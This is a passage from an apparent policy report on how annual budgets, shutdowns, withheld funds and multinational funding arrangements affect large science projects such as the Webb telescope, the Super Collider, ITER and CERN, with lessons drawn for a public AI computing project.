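| Congress grants an anomaly for the full order | October |
| Funding lapses on 11 December and it has no reserve | Nothing more until the lapse ends |

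### What happens to laboratories in a shutdown

Reserves also explain why the 2025 shutdown affected some science agencies much more than others. NASA sent about 15,000 of its roughly 18,000 civil servants home without pay until the shutdown ended. It kept enough staff to operate spacecraft and prepare the Artemis II Moon mission. NSF stopped making new awards and postponed panel meetings to review applications, but university teams could mostly continue with money it had already committed to them.

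The Energy Department's laboratories stayed open during the shutdown. Contractors run 16 of the 17 national laboratories, including those with the government's fastest supercomputers, and could keep paying their staff with funds from earlier years. The department's federal employees were less protected, and on 20 October its nuclear weapons agency furloughed about 1,400 of them.

Contractors without large enough reserves have had to close facilities. In October 2013, the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, which a nonprofit runs with NSF money, shut its US telescopes within four days after funding lapsed. NSF also reduced operations at its Antarctic research stations to a minimum, and some teams lost that year's research season.

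The government can still plan new computers during a shutdown. In late October 2025, during the shutdown, the Energy Department announced partnerships with the chip companies AMD and Nvidia to build AI supercomputers at two of its laboratories. The companies were to provide much of the equipment and capital, so the plans depended less on a new appropriation.

### When the executive withholds the money

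The President's administration sometimes refuses to spend money that Congress has approved for a project. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a President who asks Congress to cancel an appropriation can withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the administration must release the money.

Congress had classed $234 million for NSF's large construction projects, an account that also funds a new supercomputing centre in Texas, as emergency spending, which required the President's agreement. In March 2025, President Trump refused it for this and several other items. Leading appropriators from both parties argued that he had to accept all of the emergency items or none. Work on the centre continued, but its managers could no longer assume that a signed appropriations law guaranteed the money.

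Other disputes affected research more broadly. NSF cancelled more than 1,500 existing grants in the spring of 2025. In August, GAO concluded that NIH had illegally withheld research money earlier in the year. NIH still spent nearly its whole budget by the end of September, partly by paying several years of some grants in advance, which left less money for new grants.

In late August 2025, the administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. Congress has 45 days to consider such a request, and much of the money would expire before then. GAO considers this tactic, called a pocket rescission, illegal. The Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep about $4 billion frozen while a lawsuit over the money continued.

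On the second day of the shutdown that autumn, the Energy Department announced it was cancelling 321 awards worth about $7.6 billion, mostly for energy projects. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that the department had acted unconstitutionally in some of these cases because it had singled out recipients in states that voted against Trump. A ruling three months later would only partly help a computing project, because its staff and suppliers might have taken other work by then.

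The dispute over grants continued in 2026, when OMB proposed new rules for how agencies award them. Critics said the rules would let politics replace merit. Congress used the September stopgap to block the rules until 11 December, so this stopgap gave researchers some protection.

The risk of withheld funds weakens the case for giving a project a large reserve. No-year money protects the project when Congress passes a budget late, and it cannot expire during a pocket rescission, but it leaves a larger unspent sum that a hostile administration could freeze. Signing contracts early helps only in part, because the government can usually cancel a federal contract for its own convenience if it pays the supplier's costs so far, and the supplier cannot recover the profit it expected. A chip maker may therefore prefer a non-cancellable order from a private lab, or charge the government more.

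### Other countries' budgets

Britain, Germany and the European Union avoid US-style shutdowns but still face some delays. In 2025 the British government set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and their investment budgets up to 2029–30. Parliament must still approve the money each year, but the government normally has a majority and receives an advance to cover the first months. Such plans do not bind a new government. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, then revived the project the following June. If Germany's parliament has not passed a budget by January, the constitution lets the government meet its legal obligations and continue projects that earlier budgets had funded. After its coalition collapsed, Germany operated this way until the autumn of 2025, and most new projects had to wait. The EU sets spending limits for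 seven years at a time, and if its annual budget is late, it can generally spend one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. The seven-year limits give a laboratory steady funding, but those for 2021 to 2027 were set before ChatGPT, and raising them requires every member government to agree.

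## The James Webb telescope and the Superconducting Super Collider

A late budget delays a purchase by months. A project that takes a decade or more also risks getting too little money each year for the planned work. Two American science projects show how this affects costs, and that Congress may cancel a partly built machine to save money. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $9.7 billion and launched on 25 December 2021, seven and a half years after the date NASA had committed to. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, in October 1993, when it was about one-fifth complete.

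### How the telescope's cost grew

Webb detects infrared light from some of the earliest galaxies. Its 6.5-metre mirror and tennis-court-sized sunshield had to fold up inside a rocket and open in space. The astronomers who ranked it as their top large space mission in 2001 expected it to cost $1 billion and launch in 2007, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *The Next Great Observatory* (2011).

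The table shows how the estimates changed. The 2010 figures come from the *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010), by a panel led at the Senate's request by the veteran NASA engineer John Casani. The others come from GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) and Russell's *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* (2021). The 2009 entry is the cost baseline, the official cost and schedule against which NASA measures overruns.

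| Date of estimate | Total cost | Expected launch |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | $1–3.5 billion | 2007–2011 |
| March 2005 | $4.5 billion | 2013 |
| 2009 (baseline) | $4.96 billion | June 2014 |
| October 2010 (Casani's panel) | $6.5 billion | September 2015 at the earliest |
| September 2011 (replan) | $8.84 billion | October 2018 |
| June 2018 (replan) | $9.66 billion | March 2021 |

Annual budget limits caused some of the Webb telescope's early cost growth. GAO's *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope* (2006) broke down the $1 billion cost increase that NASA announced in 2005. About half came from a 22-month delay, of which 12 months were due to a late decision to use a European rocket and 10 to limits on the project's budget in fiscal 2006 and 2007. More than a third came from new requirements and other changes, and the rest was extra reserve. If every month of delay cost the same, the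 budget limits added about $230 million, or a little under a quarter of the increase.

Reviewers warned in 2006 that the Webb telescope's reserve, the money kept for unforeseen problems, was too small and would come too late. After known claims on the reserve, the project had only $29 million left for the five years to 2010, about 1.5% of its budget. The reviewers wanted a reserve of 25% to 30% over the whole project.

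NASA had a chance to correct this in July 2008, when it reviewed the project before committing to a cost and launch date. But the project's managers had not worked out a new estimate from the individual tasks, and they left out problems they had already recorded. Their budget fell from $376 million in fiscal 2009 to $191 million in fiscal 2011, although spending on such projects usually keeps rising at that stage. NASA's leaders added reserves but put most of the money in later years. The NASA centre running the project required a reserve of at least 25% of the project's budget every year, but Webb's was 17% in 2009 and over 90% from 2011. NASA's leaders believed that Webb had a 70% chance of launching in June 2014 for nearly $5 billion, while the panel thought it had no chance.

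The timing of the reserve mattered because managers postponed work to the next year when a year's money ran out. The panel found that postponed work typically cost two to three times as much, since other tasks depended on it. If a component arrives a year late, the project still has to pay the engineers who were going to test it and the teams waiting for the test results. The extra cost used up part of the next year's money, so managers postponed more work.

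By the panel's figures, NASA's 2008 baseline would have been $341 million higher if it had included the known problems and a 25% reserve. Two years later the panel expected Webb to cost about $1.5 billion more than the baseline, so the bad estimate directly explains perhaps a quarter of the overrun. That share would rise to more than 40% using an independent estimate made at the time of the baseline, which was $643 million higher. Postponed work was probably a large part of the remainder, but some of it must have come from problems that nobody knew about in 2008.

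Technical faults did little to raise the cost in those two years. The panel called Webb's technical performance commendable and blamed budgeting and management. Faults mattered more later, when workers assembling the spacecraft found design problems and made mistakes, such as cleaning valves with the wrong solvent. The 2018 replan, which followed these problems, added 29 months and $828 million. The $828 million was 18% of the $4.7 billion cost increase after 2009, and the rest came in the 2011 replan.

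To limit that increase, Casani's panel had proposed adding about $250 million in each of fiscal 2011 and 2012, which would have brought the 2011 budget to $710 million. It warned that without this money, Webb would launch in 2016 or later and the added cost would probably exceed the savings. But Congress funded fiscal 2011 with a full-year stopgap, and NASA spent only about $477 million on the telescope. The replan's total was $2.3 billion higher than the panel's. Some of that difference would have arisen even with the extra money, because the panel had no time for a detailed estimate and the replan included 13 months of spare time in the schedule.

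NASA shares the blame with Congress. Senate appropriators pointed out in 2011 that the agency had never asked for enough money for Webb. Its astrophysics division gave the telescope what it could afford alongside other missions, instead of what the schedule required. A public AI project inside a larger agency could be underfunded in the same way even if the legislature were generous.

### The attempt to cancel it

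In July 2011 House appropriators proposed giving Webb nothing for fiscal 2012. They wanted to make an example of it and to relieve the pressure on NASA's other science missions, according to *Recent Developments on James Webb Space Telescope* (2011) in FYI, the science policy newsletter of the American Institute of Physics. The full committee rejected an amendment to restore $200 million in a voice vote, according to *Schiff Amendment to Provide FY 2012 Funding for James Webb Space Telescope* (2011), also in FYI.

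Senate appropriators instead offered Webb more money than the administration had requested. Barbara Mikulski, the senator in charge of NASA's budget, had also asked for the independent review. She represented Maryland, home of the NASA centre that managed Webb and the institute that now operates it. Her House counterpart, Frank Wolf, complained in September that the administration had not named one specific cut to pay for the telescope, and that researchers in other fields were already organising to protect their own missions.

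The final law, passed in November, gave Webb about $530 million and capped its development cost at $8 billion. When the 2018 replan exceeded the cap, Congress raised it rather than cancel a nearly finished telescope.

### The collider's estimates and its missing partners

The Superconducting Super Collider would have smashed protons together in a 54-mile ring south of Dallas. In 1987 the Energy Department told Congress that it would cost $5.3 billion and be ready in 1996. By January 1991 the estimate was $8.25 billion, with completion in 1999. In June 1993, GAO's Victor Rezendes told a House subcommittee that the total would exceed $11 billion (Rezendes (1993), *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*). The new completion date was the end of 2002.

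Much of the increase up to 1991 came from the design. According to Riordan (2016), a physicist who co-wrote a history of the project, the collider's designers concluded in late 1989 that they needed roughly $2 billion more to be confident of reaching the planned collision rate. One prominent physicist suggested a slightly less powerful machine, which would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars, but almost everyone else wanted to keep the full design.

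The last increase, from $8.25 billion to $11 billion, had different causes. About $1.2 billion was for items the department had always left out of its estimate, such as part of the two particle detectors. At least another $1.6 billion, more than half of the increase, came from the Clinton administration's plan to spend less each year and finish three years later. The higher total gave opponents another reason to cancel the project.

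The collider also had real overruns. By August 1992 the main construction contractor was 51% over budget on the work it had done, Rezendes told another committee in *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993). The project's managers also had no reliable system for tracking costs, so nobody could give Congress a firm total. They had identified further increases and considered at least $600 million of them likely.

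The Energy Department had counted on $1.7 billion from other countries for the collider. By December 1992 it had received about $15 million, and in January 1993 it was confident of getting only $400 million by 1999. It needed a large contribution from Japan but never got one. Riordan traces the failure to how the Reagan administration had presented the collider, as a way to restore American leadership in particle physics. Other countries could join only as junior partners, after Americans had already designed the machine and chosen its site. A government that wants partners for a joint AI project would do better to bring them in before it chooses the site and the design.

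### How support in Congress collapsed

A large majority of the House supported the collider's construction, but that support collapsed within three years. The table combines vote counts from Riordan, Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 446* and three AIP articles from 1993: *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station*, *Back from the Precipice* and *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*.

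| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | House | 331 | 92 |
| June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 |
| August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 |
| June 1993 | House | 150 | 280 |
| September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 |
| October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 |

In 1992 the Senate secured funding for the collider when the two chambers negotiated the final bill. In 1993 the negotiators again agreed to fund the collider in full, after keeping its House critics out of the talks. But the House sent them back with instructions to end the project, which they did on 21 October.

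The United States had spent about $2 billion on the Super Collider, according to GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994). Crews had dug 11 miles of tunnel, and Congress provided $640 million to begin the shutdown, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Terminating the Super Collider*. The administration had requested the same amount to continue construction that year.

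The money already invested in the Superconducting Super Collider protected it less than experts expected. In April 1992, GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* predicted that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew, even if costs rose and foreign money did not arrive. The House voted to cancel the project two months later.

### Why Congress finished one and not the other

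The deficit can't explain the difference by itself, because Congress was trying to cut spending in both 1993 and 2011. Both projects had also gone far over budget, and both had more support in the Senate than in the House.

Webb was much further along than the collider. The panel's figures imply that NASA had spent about $3.6 billion by the autumn of 2010, more than half of what the panel thought the telescope would cost. The Texas crews had built about a fifth of the collider. The panel had also found that Webb's technology worked and that money and better management could fix its other problems, whereas GAO was telling Congress that the collider's cost was still unknown.

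Foreign partners had also committed to Webb. Europe was providing the rocket and scientific instruments, and Canada the guidance sensor. Cancelling the telescope would have broken agreements with both.

The collider also lost a powerful ally when President George H. W. Bush, who considered Texas his home state, left office in January 1993. That year, 81 of the 113 new House members who voted on the collider opposed it, many after promising voters they would cut spending. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the opposition, praised the science but told the House that it "simply is not affordable science". According to *Looking Back* (1993), from AIP's FYI, few members could have explained what the machine was for.

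The space station offers a closer comparison, because the same Congress voted on it and the collider in the same month. In June 1993 the House kept the station by a single vote. That vote was on an authorization, so it didn't settle the station's funding, which the House approved a week later. Like the collider, the station had cost problems, but its contracts supported more jobs in more places. It also had European, Japanese and Canadian partners, and Russia joined later that year. Spreading contracts widely may therefore protect a project's budget, but an AI cluster split between many districts to win votes could be slower and more expensive than one at the best site.

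Mars Sample Return shows that partners and sunk costs are sometimes not enough to save a project. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to bring home rock samples that a rover has been collecting on Mars since 2021. The Senate, which had saved Webb, turned against this mission first. In July 2023 its appropriators threatened to end the mission unless NASA could keep the total cost to $5.3 billion, and two months later an independent review estimated $8 billion to $11 billion. While Congress argued over the budget, NASA prepared for the lowest proposed sum, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which led the work, laid off about 530 people in February 2024. In January 2026 Congress ended the existing programme and left $110 million for work on future Mars missions.

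These cases show that a project can lose its funding long after legislators have voted to build it, and that a rising cost estimate makes this more likely. Managers therefore have a reason to quote a low figure at the start, which makes later increases more likely. A handful of cases can't show which of the differences between the projects mattered most.

### What a yearly cap adds to the bill

A stretch-out is a delay caused by a yearly spending cap. It raises the total cost because the project must pay its staff and run its facilities for longer.

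Suppose a project needs $2.0 billion of hardware and a team that costs $0.3 billion a year. If it receives $1.3 billion a year, it has $1.0 billion left for hardware after paying the team, so it finishes in two years for $2.6 billion. If the legislature caps it at $0.8 billion a year, only $0.5 billion is left, so it takes four years and costs $3.2 billion. The 38% cut in the yearly budget doubles the schedule and raises the total cost by 23%.

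In general, if H is the cost of the hardware, T the yearly cost of the team and B the yearly budget:

years = H / (B − T)

total cost = H × B / (B − T)

The total rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the budget approaches the cost of the team.

| Yearly budget | Left for hardware each year | Years to finish | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 billion | $1.0 billion | 2 | $2.6 billion |
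| $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion | 4 | $3.2 billion |
| $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion | 10 | $5.0 billion |
| $0.3 billion | Nothing | Never | No limit |

The collider's laboratory found the same pattern when it calculated the effect of two caps on annual federal funding. A cap of $650 million would delay the collider by 18 months and add $570 million to its cost. Under a cap of $550 million, the project would never finish, because overheads and inflation would use up most of the money after fiscal 2000. The administration's plan included $551 million for fiscal 1995 and only slightly more in the next two years. It depended on a large increase in fiscal 1998, which a later Congress would have had to approve. An Energy Department official objected that managers could reorganise the work if they knew about a cap in advance, but agreed that this would help only up to a point.

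These calculations include inflation, so they overstate the real loss. But the formula also leaves out any extra cost of postponing work, which makes the loss look smaller. If Webb's experience is typical, that extra cost is large for projects with many interdependent parts.

For an AI project, the age of the chips makes a stretch-out worse in one way and better in another. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, if the hardware in the example consists entirely of chips bought in equal yearly batches, the four-year project's first batch is three years old when it buys its last, and the same computing power would cost 54% less to buy new. Replacing all $2.0 billion of its chips with equivalent computing power would then cost only about $1.4 billion, compared with nearly $1.8 billion for the two-year project when it buys its last batch.

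On the other hand, later purchases get better chips, so the four-year project ends up with about 35% more computing power than the two-year project for the same hardware spending. This would be a good bargain for scientists in no hurry. But a rival that doubles its spending each year and buys the same improving chips expands its computing almost sevenfold in the two extra years. Relative to that rival, the four-year project at completion is only a fifth as large as the two-year project was at its completion.

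A capped project might do better to save its hardware money and buy all its chips in the fourth year. That would give it over 40% more computing than buying in batches. But it would have no chips for three years and would need permission to carry the money over. Its savings, which would reach $1.5 billion before the final year, would also be an easy target for a legislature looking for cuts.

### Are data centres like telescopes?

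Overruns are common in large projects, whoever pays for them. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has collected data on more than 16,000 projects worldwide. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that fewer than half stayed within budget and only 8.5% met both budget and schedule. The table gives some of their results, adjusted for inflation and measured against the estimate at the time of the decision to build.

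| Type of project | Average overrun | Share with an overrun of 50% or more | Average overrun in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% | 206% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% | 119% |
| Tunnels | 37% | 28% | 103% |
| Power transmission | 8% | 4% | 166% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

Webb's 95% overrun after 2009, not adjusted for inflation, looks typical of aerospace projects that run far over budget. Flyvbjerg blames overruns mainly on optimism and on promoters who deliberately quote low figures to get approval. Both probably affected Webb and the collider, and both can cause overruns in projects that don't depend on an annual budget vote.

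Private owners have had similar trouble. The privately financed Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost 80% more to build than forecast. In Georgia, a group of utilities led by an investor-owned company added two reactors to the Vogtle nuclear plant. The cost rose from about $14 billion to around $35 billion, and the reactors started operating about seven years late.

Annual votes do not always lead to large overruns. According to GAO's *Assessments of Major Projects* (2021), NASA's major projects in development had gone a combined $9.6 billion over their baselines by 2021, but Webb and one very large rocket accounted for $7.1 billion of that. NASA's other projects also depended on Congress, and most had much smaller problems. Using Webb and the collider as examples therefore makes yearly budgets look more harmful than they usually are.

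Flyvbjerg's table does not include data centres. He attributes solar power's good record to builders installing the same small unit thousands of times, so they learn quickly and a fault in one unit does not stop the others. AI chips are also standard units, made in factories and sold at prices the buyer knows in advance, and some public supercomputers have arrived on budget. The building and its power supply carry more risk. Suppose chips account for 60% of a data centre's budget and arrive at the agreed price, while everything else overruns by 62%, the average for buildings. The whole project would go 25% over budget, much less than a typical aerospace project.

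Information technology projects carry a different risk. Most finish close to budget, but almost one in five goes far over. These projects are mainly software systems that an organisation has to adapt to its own work, so they are a poor guide to buying chips. They may be a better guide to building the software that connects tens of thousands of chips for one training run, especially in a new public body with no experience of such work.

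A budget cut also does less damage to a computing cluster because the cluster is built from standard units. It can still do most of its work with four-fifths of its chips, whereas a telescope missing a fifth of its parts is useless. Postponing a chip order should therefore cost far less than postponing work on Webb did. But this also makes cuts more tempting, since a legislature can trim the order a little every year without cancelling the project.

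The biggest difference is competition, as Baldi noted. Webb was years late but still the most powerful space telescope ever launched, because nobody else had built one like it. The collider had a rival in the European laboratory CERN, whose machine found the Higgs boson in 2012. A late AI project would have several rivals, all replacing their best models while it waited for chips.

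## ITER, CERN and the European Space Agency

Several governments can share the cost of a project that none of them wants to fund alone, but the project then depends on several budget processes instead of one. This dependence has badly hurt ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the European Space Agency (ESA) have different rules and steadier funding.

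### What ITER's members owe

ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine whose magnets hold a plasma (ionized gas) hot enough for hydrogen nuclei to fuse. It is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not supply electricity. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community. They signed the founding agreement in November 2006.

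Euratom, as host, pays 45.46% of ITER's construction cost and the other six members pay 9.09% each, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). France provides a fifth of Euratom's share. As host, Euratom cannot withdraw from the project. Once the machine is running, Euratom will pay 34% of the costs, the United States and Japan 13% each, and the other members 10% each.

ITER's members contribute about 90% of the machine in kind, as parts they make and deliver themselves, according to slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). Each member has its own agency, which orders the parts mainly from that member's companies. The member receives a fixed credit for each part and pays for any cost overrun itself. Legislators tend to like this system because the money stays in their own country and they don't pay for other countries' mistakes. In 2005 Congress made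 the second point a condition of US participation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025).

The drawback is that the central organisation has to assemble parts it did not buy and cannot dismiss the suppliers. For example, Europe is making five of the nine sectors of the reactor's vacuum chamber, and South Korea made the other four.

### Two decades of new dates

Most of the table's dates up to 2016 come from Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Deuterium and tritium are the two forms of hydrogen that ITER needs for its main experiments.

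| Plan | First operation | Deuterium–tritium operation | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – | About €5 billion for construction |
| 2010–2012 | 2019, then 2020 | – | About €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | About $5 billion more |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more |

The nine-year slip in the last row overstates how much time ITER lost. The 2025 date was for a brief test at less than 1% of the full plasma current, in a machine that still lacked important parts. ITER's managers dropped the test and now plan to start with a more complete machine and 27 months of research. According to the ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the new plan delays full magnetic energy by three years, to 2036, and deuterium–tritium operation by four.

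ITER's governing council endorsed the overall approach in November 2024 but asked for further work to reduce costs and risks (ITER Organization, *35th ITER Council Meeting*, 2024). A year later, the council noted that the project was slightly ahead of the new plan's schedule and had spent less than expected (ITER Organization, *37th ITER Council Meeting*, 2025). In July 2026, engineers installed the sixth of the nine chamber modules almost six months early (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026).

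### Why nobody knows the total cost

No one can add up ITER's cost reliably, because each member keeps its own accounts for the parts it makes. The members value these contributions in an artificial currency, the ITER Unit of Account, which was worth $1,000 in January 1989 and €2,082 in 2024. A member may spend far more or far less on a part than the value assigned to it under the agreement.

Different methods therefore give wildly different totals.

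| Method | Implied total |
|---|---|
| Initial $10 billion plus the increases of 2016 and 2024 | $20 billion |
| 2014 estimate in 2023 dollars plus the 2024 increase | $32 billion |
| Europe's expected cost divided by its 45.46% share | €57 billion |
| US expected cost divided by its 9.09% share | $72 billion |

The first two rows use figures from the same Congressional Research Service report. The third starts from the €25.8 billion that EU auditors expected Europe's share to cost, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). The fourth starts from the US estimate of $6.5 billion, which includes a reserve and cash payments until 2040. Neither of the last two rows is a good estimate of the total cost, since the same component can cost much less to make in China or India than in the United States.

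ITER's members contribute mostly components rather than cash, so no parliament has voted on ITER's full price, and nobody can say by what percentage the project has overrun. A joint AI project that bought its chips with pooled cash would avoid this problem.

### The missing US payment of 2008

President Bush asked Congress for $160 million in fiscal 2008 for ITER, which had been first on the Energy Department's 20-year list of planned facilities. The final law came almost three months late and provided $10.7 million for related research but nothing for the US contribution. Congress also barred the department from making up the loss with other fusion money, according to AIP's *Budget Cycle Closing With Disappointing DOE Science Outcome* (2007).

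The cut resulted from a dispute over total spending and had little to do with ITER's merits. Congress had wanted to spend more than the President, but lost and had to fit its bills under his total. Physics Today's *Increased funding for physical sciences evaporates after budget showdown* (2008) describes two US particle physics laboratories planning to cut hundreds of jobs after the same dispute.

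Raymond Orbach, the US Department of Energy's head of science, wrote to ITER's director in January 2008 that the United States would put off its cash payment for the year, postpone some design and research, and not start ordering the parts that take longest to make (*USDOE Reacts to ITER Funding Cuts* (2008)). It kept its staff at ITER and its seats on the committees. A supplemental law that summer added roughly $15 million. The first large sum, $124 million, came only in the fiscal 2009 budget, which negotiators agreed on in February 2009, nearly five months into the fiscal year. By then the US team had struggled for two years to keep even a minimal staff, according to *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009).

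The lost year probably did little damage to ITER as a whole, because the detailed design was not final until 2010. The same cut during assembly would have done much more damage.

### US payments since then

US funding has kept swinging. These are the Congressional Research Service's figures for selected years, in 2023 dollars:

| Fiscal year | US budget for ITER | Share of the US fusion budget |
|---|---|---|
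| 2007 | $90 million | 19% |
| 2008 | $37 million | 9% |
| 2010 | $189 million | 32% |
| 2011 | $109 million | 22% |
| 2014 | $255 million | 40% |
| 2017 | $62 million | 13% |
| 2020 | $280 million | 36% |
| 2024 | $240 million | 30% |

These sums are hard to compare with what the United States owed, because it owes ITER mostly parts rather than cash. In 2017 it contributed $50 million of a scheduled $105 million, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. budget bill doubles funding for ITER nuclear fusion project*. The administration planned $63 million for 2018, and Congress raised that to $122 million. Bernard Bigot, ITER's director at the time, said the increase meant he would not have to announce delays that year.

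The total has also grown far beyond what Congress first expected. In 2005 the Energy Department estimated the US contribution at $1.1 billion, with completion in 2013. By 2014 it expected $3.9 billion and completion in 2032, according to a GAO review cited by AIP. The present estimate is $6.5 billion, with completion in 2040. The United States had provided $2.9 billion of that, or 45%, by the end of fiscal 2023.

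After the $240 million for 2024 and $200 million for 2025, the United States would need to pay an average of about $210 million a year until 2040 to provide the rest of its contribution to ITER. The administration requested $77.5 million for 2026 while it reconsidered ITER's place in US fusion policy, according to the US Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2026 Congressional Justification*.

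### How much of the delay came from money

ITER's leaders rarely blame funding for the delays. In 2024 they attributed them to the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, poor quality and optimistic planning. Becoulet, a senior ITER official, gave a similar list and added late deliveries and trouble with the nuclear regulator. Funding may still have contributed, because officials who depend on seven governments have good reason not to criticise them in public, and a part can arrive late because its maker was short of money.

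Faulty parts clearly caused much of ITER's delay. Some chamber sectors were the wrong shape for welding, and cooling pipes on the thermal shields had corroded. Nuclear Engineering International reports that managers abandoned the 2025 test because it would have meant running the machine with known defects.

Design changes also added time and cost. ITER's managers switched the inner wall from beryllium to tungsten, which will probably add about $1 billion to the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service. The switch improves the machine because tungsten wears away more slowly and is less dangerous to workers.

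Divided management made ITER harder to build. A change to one part can affect parts from several other countries, and the central organisation has to negotiate with each country's agency. An independent review in 2014 found the project in "a malaise" and called for an overhaul of its leadership.

Funding measurably affected at least one member's contribution. According to AIP, the US Energy Department compared two schedules for the US contribution in 2016. Being ready for first operation in 2025 would cost $4.65 billion, with annual payments peaking at $275 million. Being ready in 2028 would cost $4.76 billion, with annual payments peaking at $250 million. Lowering the peak by $25 million would therefore add three years and $110 million, a typical stretch-out. Congress provided much less than either peak in the next three years, and the department later planned to finish its first set of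 parts in December 2028.

US budgets alone might have delayed ITER's first test by up to three years if everything else had been ready. But nothing else was, and by October 2020 ITER's leaders had publicly admitted that they would miss the 2025 target. When several parts of a project are late, speeding up the slowest helps only until the next slowest delays the finish, so separate estimates of the delay from money, defects and management can't simply be added together.

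### The shortfall of 2026

In June 2026 the ITER council told the organisation to plan for about €170 million a year less than expected, or 20% of its annual income, because several members would pay less cash between 2026 and 2028. The only detailed account is a protest letter from staff unions, Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026). The unions opposed the resulting job cuts, so they are not neutral, but they quote the director's messages to staff at length. They do not name the members that would pay less. In its public statement after the meeting, the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), the council praised the project's progress and did not mention the shortfall.

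The organisation responded by postponing work on about twenty systems, which should reduce payments by about €200 million by the end of 2028. It also planned to cut 6% to 8% of its posts, or roughly 65 to 87 of its 1,091 staff. Staff cost €190 million in 2024, so this would save perhaps €11 million to €15 million a year. Together these measures cover a little over half of the shortfall, and reserves or further savings must cover the rest.

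ITER's construction department told staff it intended to catch up on the postponed work when cash flow improved, possibly before 2029. The unions reply that the engineers who know how to do the work will have left by then. Their objection has merit because the job cuts save less than a tenth of the shortfall and may be the hardest of the measures to reverse.

Political disputes between members are another risk. Russia still makes parts for ITER despite the EU's sanctions over its war in Ukraine, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) discusses. Expelling Russia would mean finding new makers for specialised parts during assembly.

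### The odds with seven treasuries

A simple calculation shows why several payers can be a problem even when each one is reliable. Suppose each of seven members pays on time in 95% of years, and that one member's lateness has no bearing on another's. The chance that all seven pay on time in a given year is

0.95^7 ≈ 0.70

so about three years in ten have at least one late payment. The chance of ten clean years in a row is only about 3%. With 25 members, as at CERN, all would pay on time in just 28% of years.

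The effect of a late contribution depends on what is missing. On average, 95% of the money arrives on time, however many members there are. If members pay cash, a late payer leaves a small shortfall in the budget. With ITER's shares, a reserve of one-eleventh of the yearly budget would cover a late payment from any one of the six smaller members.

| Reserve, as a share of the yearly budget | Years in which the project has its full budget |
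|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One-eleventh (one small member) | 92% |
| Two-elevenths (two small members) | 95% |
| Five-elevenths (Euratom) | 99% |

The table assumes that the project refills the reserve before the next late payment. If members contribute parts instead of cash, a reserve helps much less, since spare cash can't quickly replace a missing magnet. The 70% figure then describes the project's position better. A missing contribution would disrupt an AI cluster less, because chips from one member could replace another's.

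Late payments are probably correlated rather than independent, because a recession, pandemic or war strains several budgets in the same year, and a government may hold back its own payment when it sees another do so. Suppose one year in twenty is a crisis in which each member has a 50% chance of paying late, and the risk in normal years is low enough to keep the overall average at 5%. All seven members then pay on time in 79% of years, more often than if their payments were independent. But the chance of three or more late payments in one year rises from 0.4% to nearly 4%, and a reserve big enough for one late payer would be too small in those years. ITER's 2026 shortfall, in which several members cut their payments together, looks more like the correlated case.

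### CERN and the Large Hadron Collider

CERN has 25 member states, and its founding treaty requires each to contribute cash. Shares depend on recent national income, so Germany pays about a fifth and the smallest members less than 1%. The governing council approves the budget by a two-thirds majority, so no single government can block it. National parliaments still have to provide the money, but because the treaty requires it, the contribution is more like a debt than a grant they can reconsider every year.

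Member states can leave CERN. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and Austria announced its withdrawal in 2009 but reversed the decision within days. Because each member pays a limited share of the budget, the laboratory could keep operating without either country.

Members can also agree to pay less. In 1996 Germany, which was still paying for reunification, pressed for a lower contribution, and CERN's council cut all contributions by roughly 7% to 9%. In the same decision it approved construction of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in one stage, with no reserve for unexpected costs. CERN budgeted CHF 2.6 billion for the accelerator and planned to finish it in 2005.

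In 2001 CERN's managers announced that the Large Hadron Collider would cost about CHF 480 million (18%) more than planned. With detectors, computing and other costs, the shortfall came to about CHF 850 million. The member states refused to raise their contributions, so CERN cut staff and other research, shut down its older accelerators for 2005 and spread the payments over more years. In December 2002 it also borrowed €300 million, or roughly CHF 440 million, from the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm.

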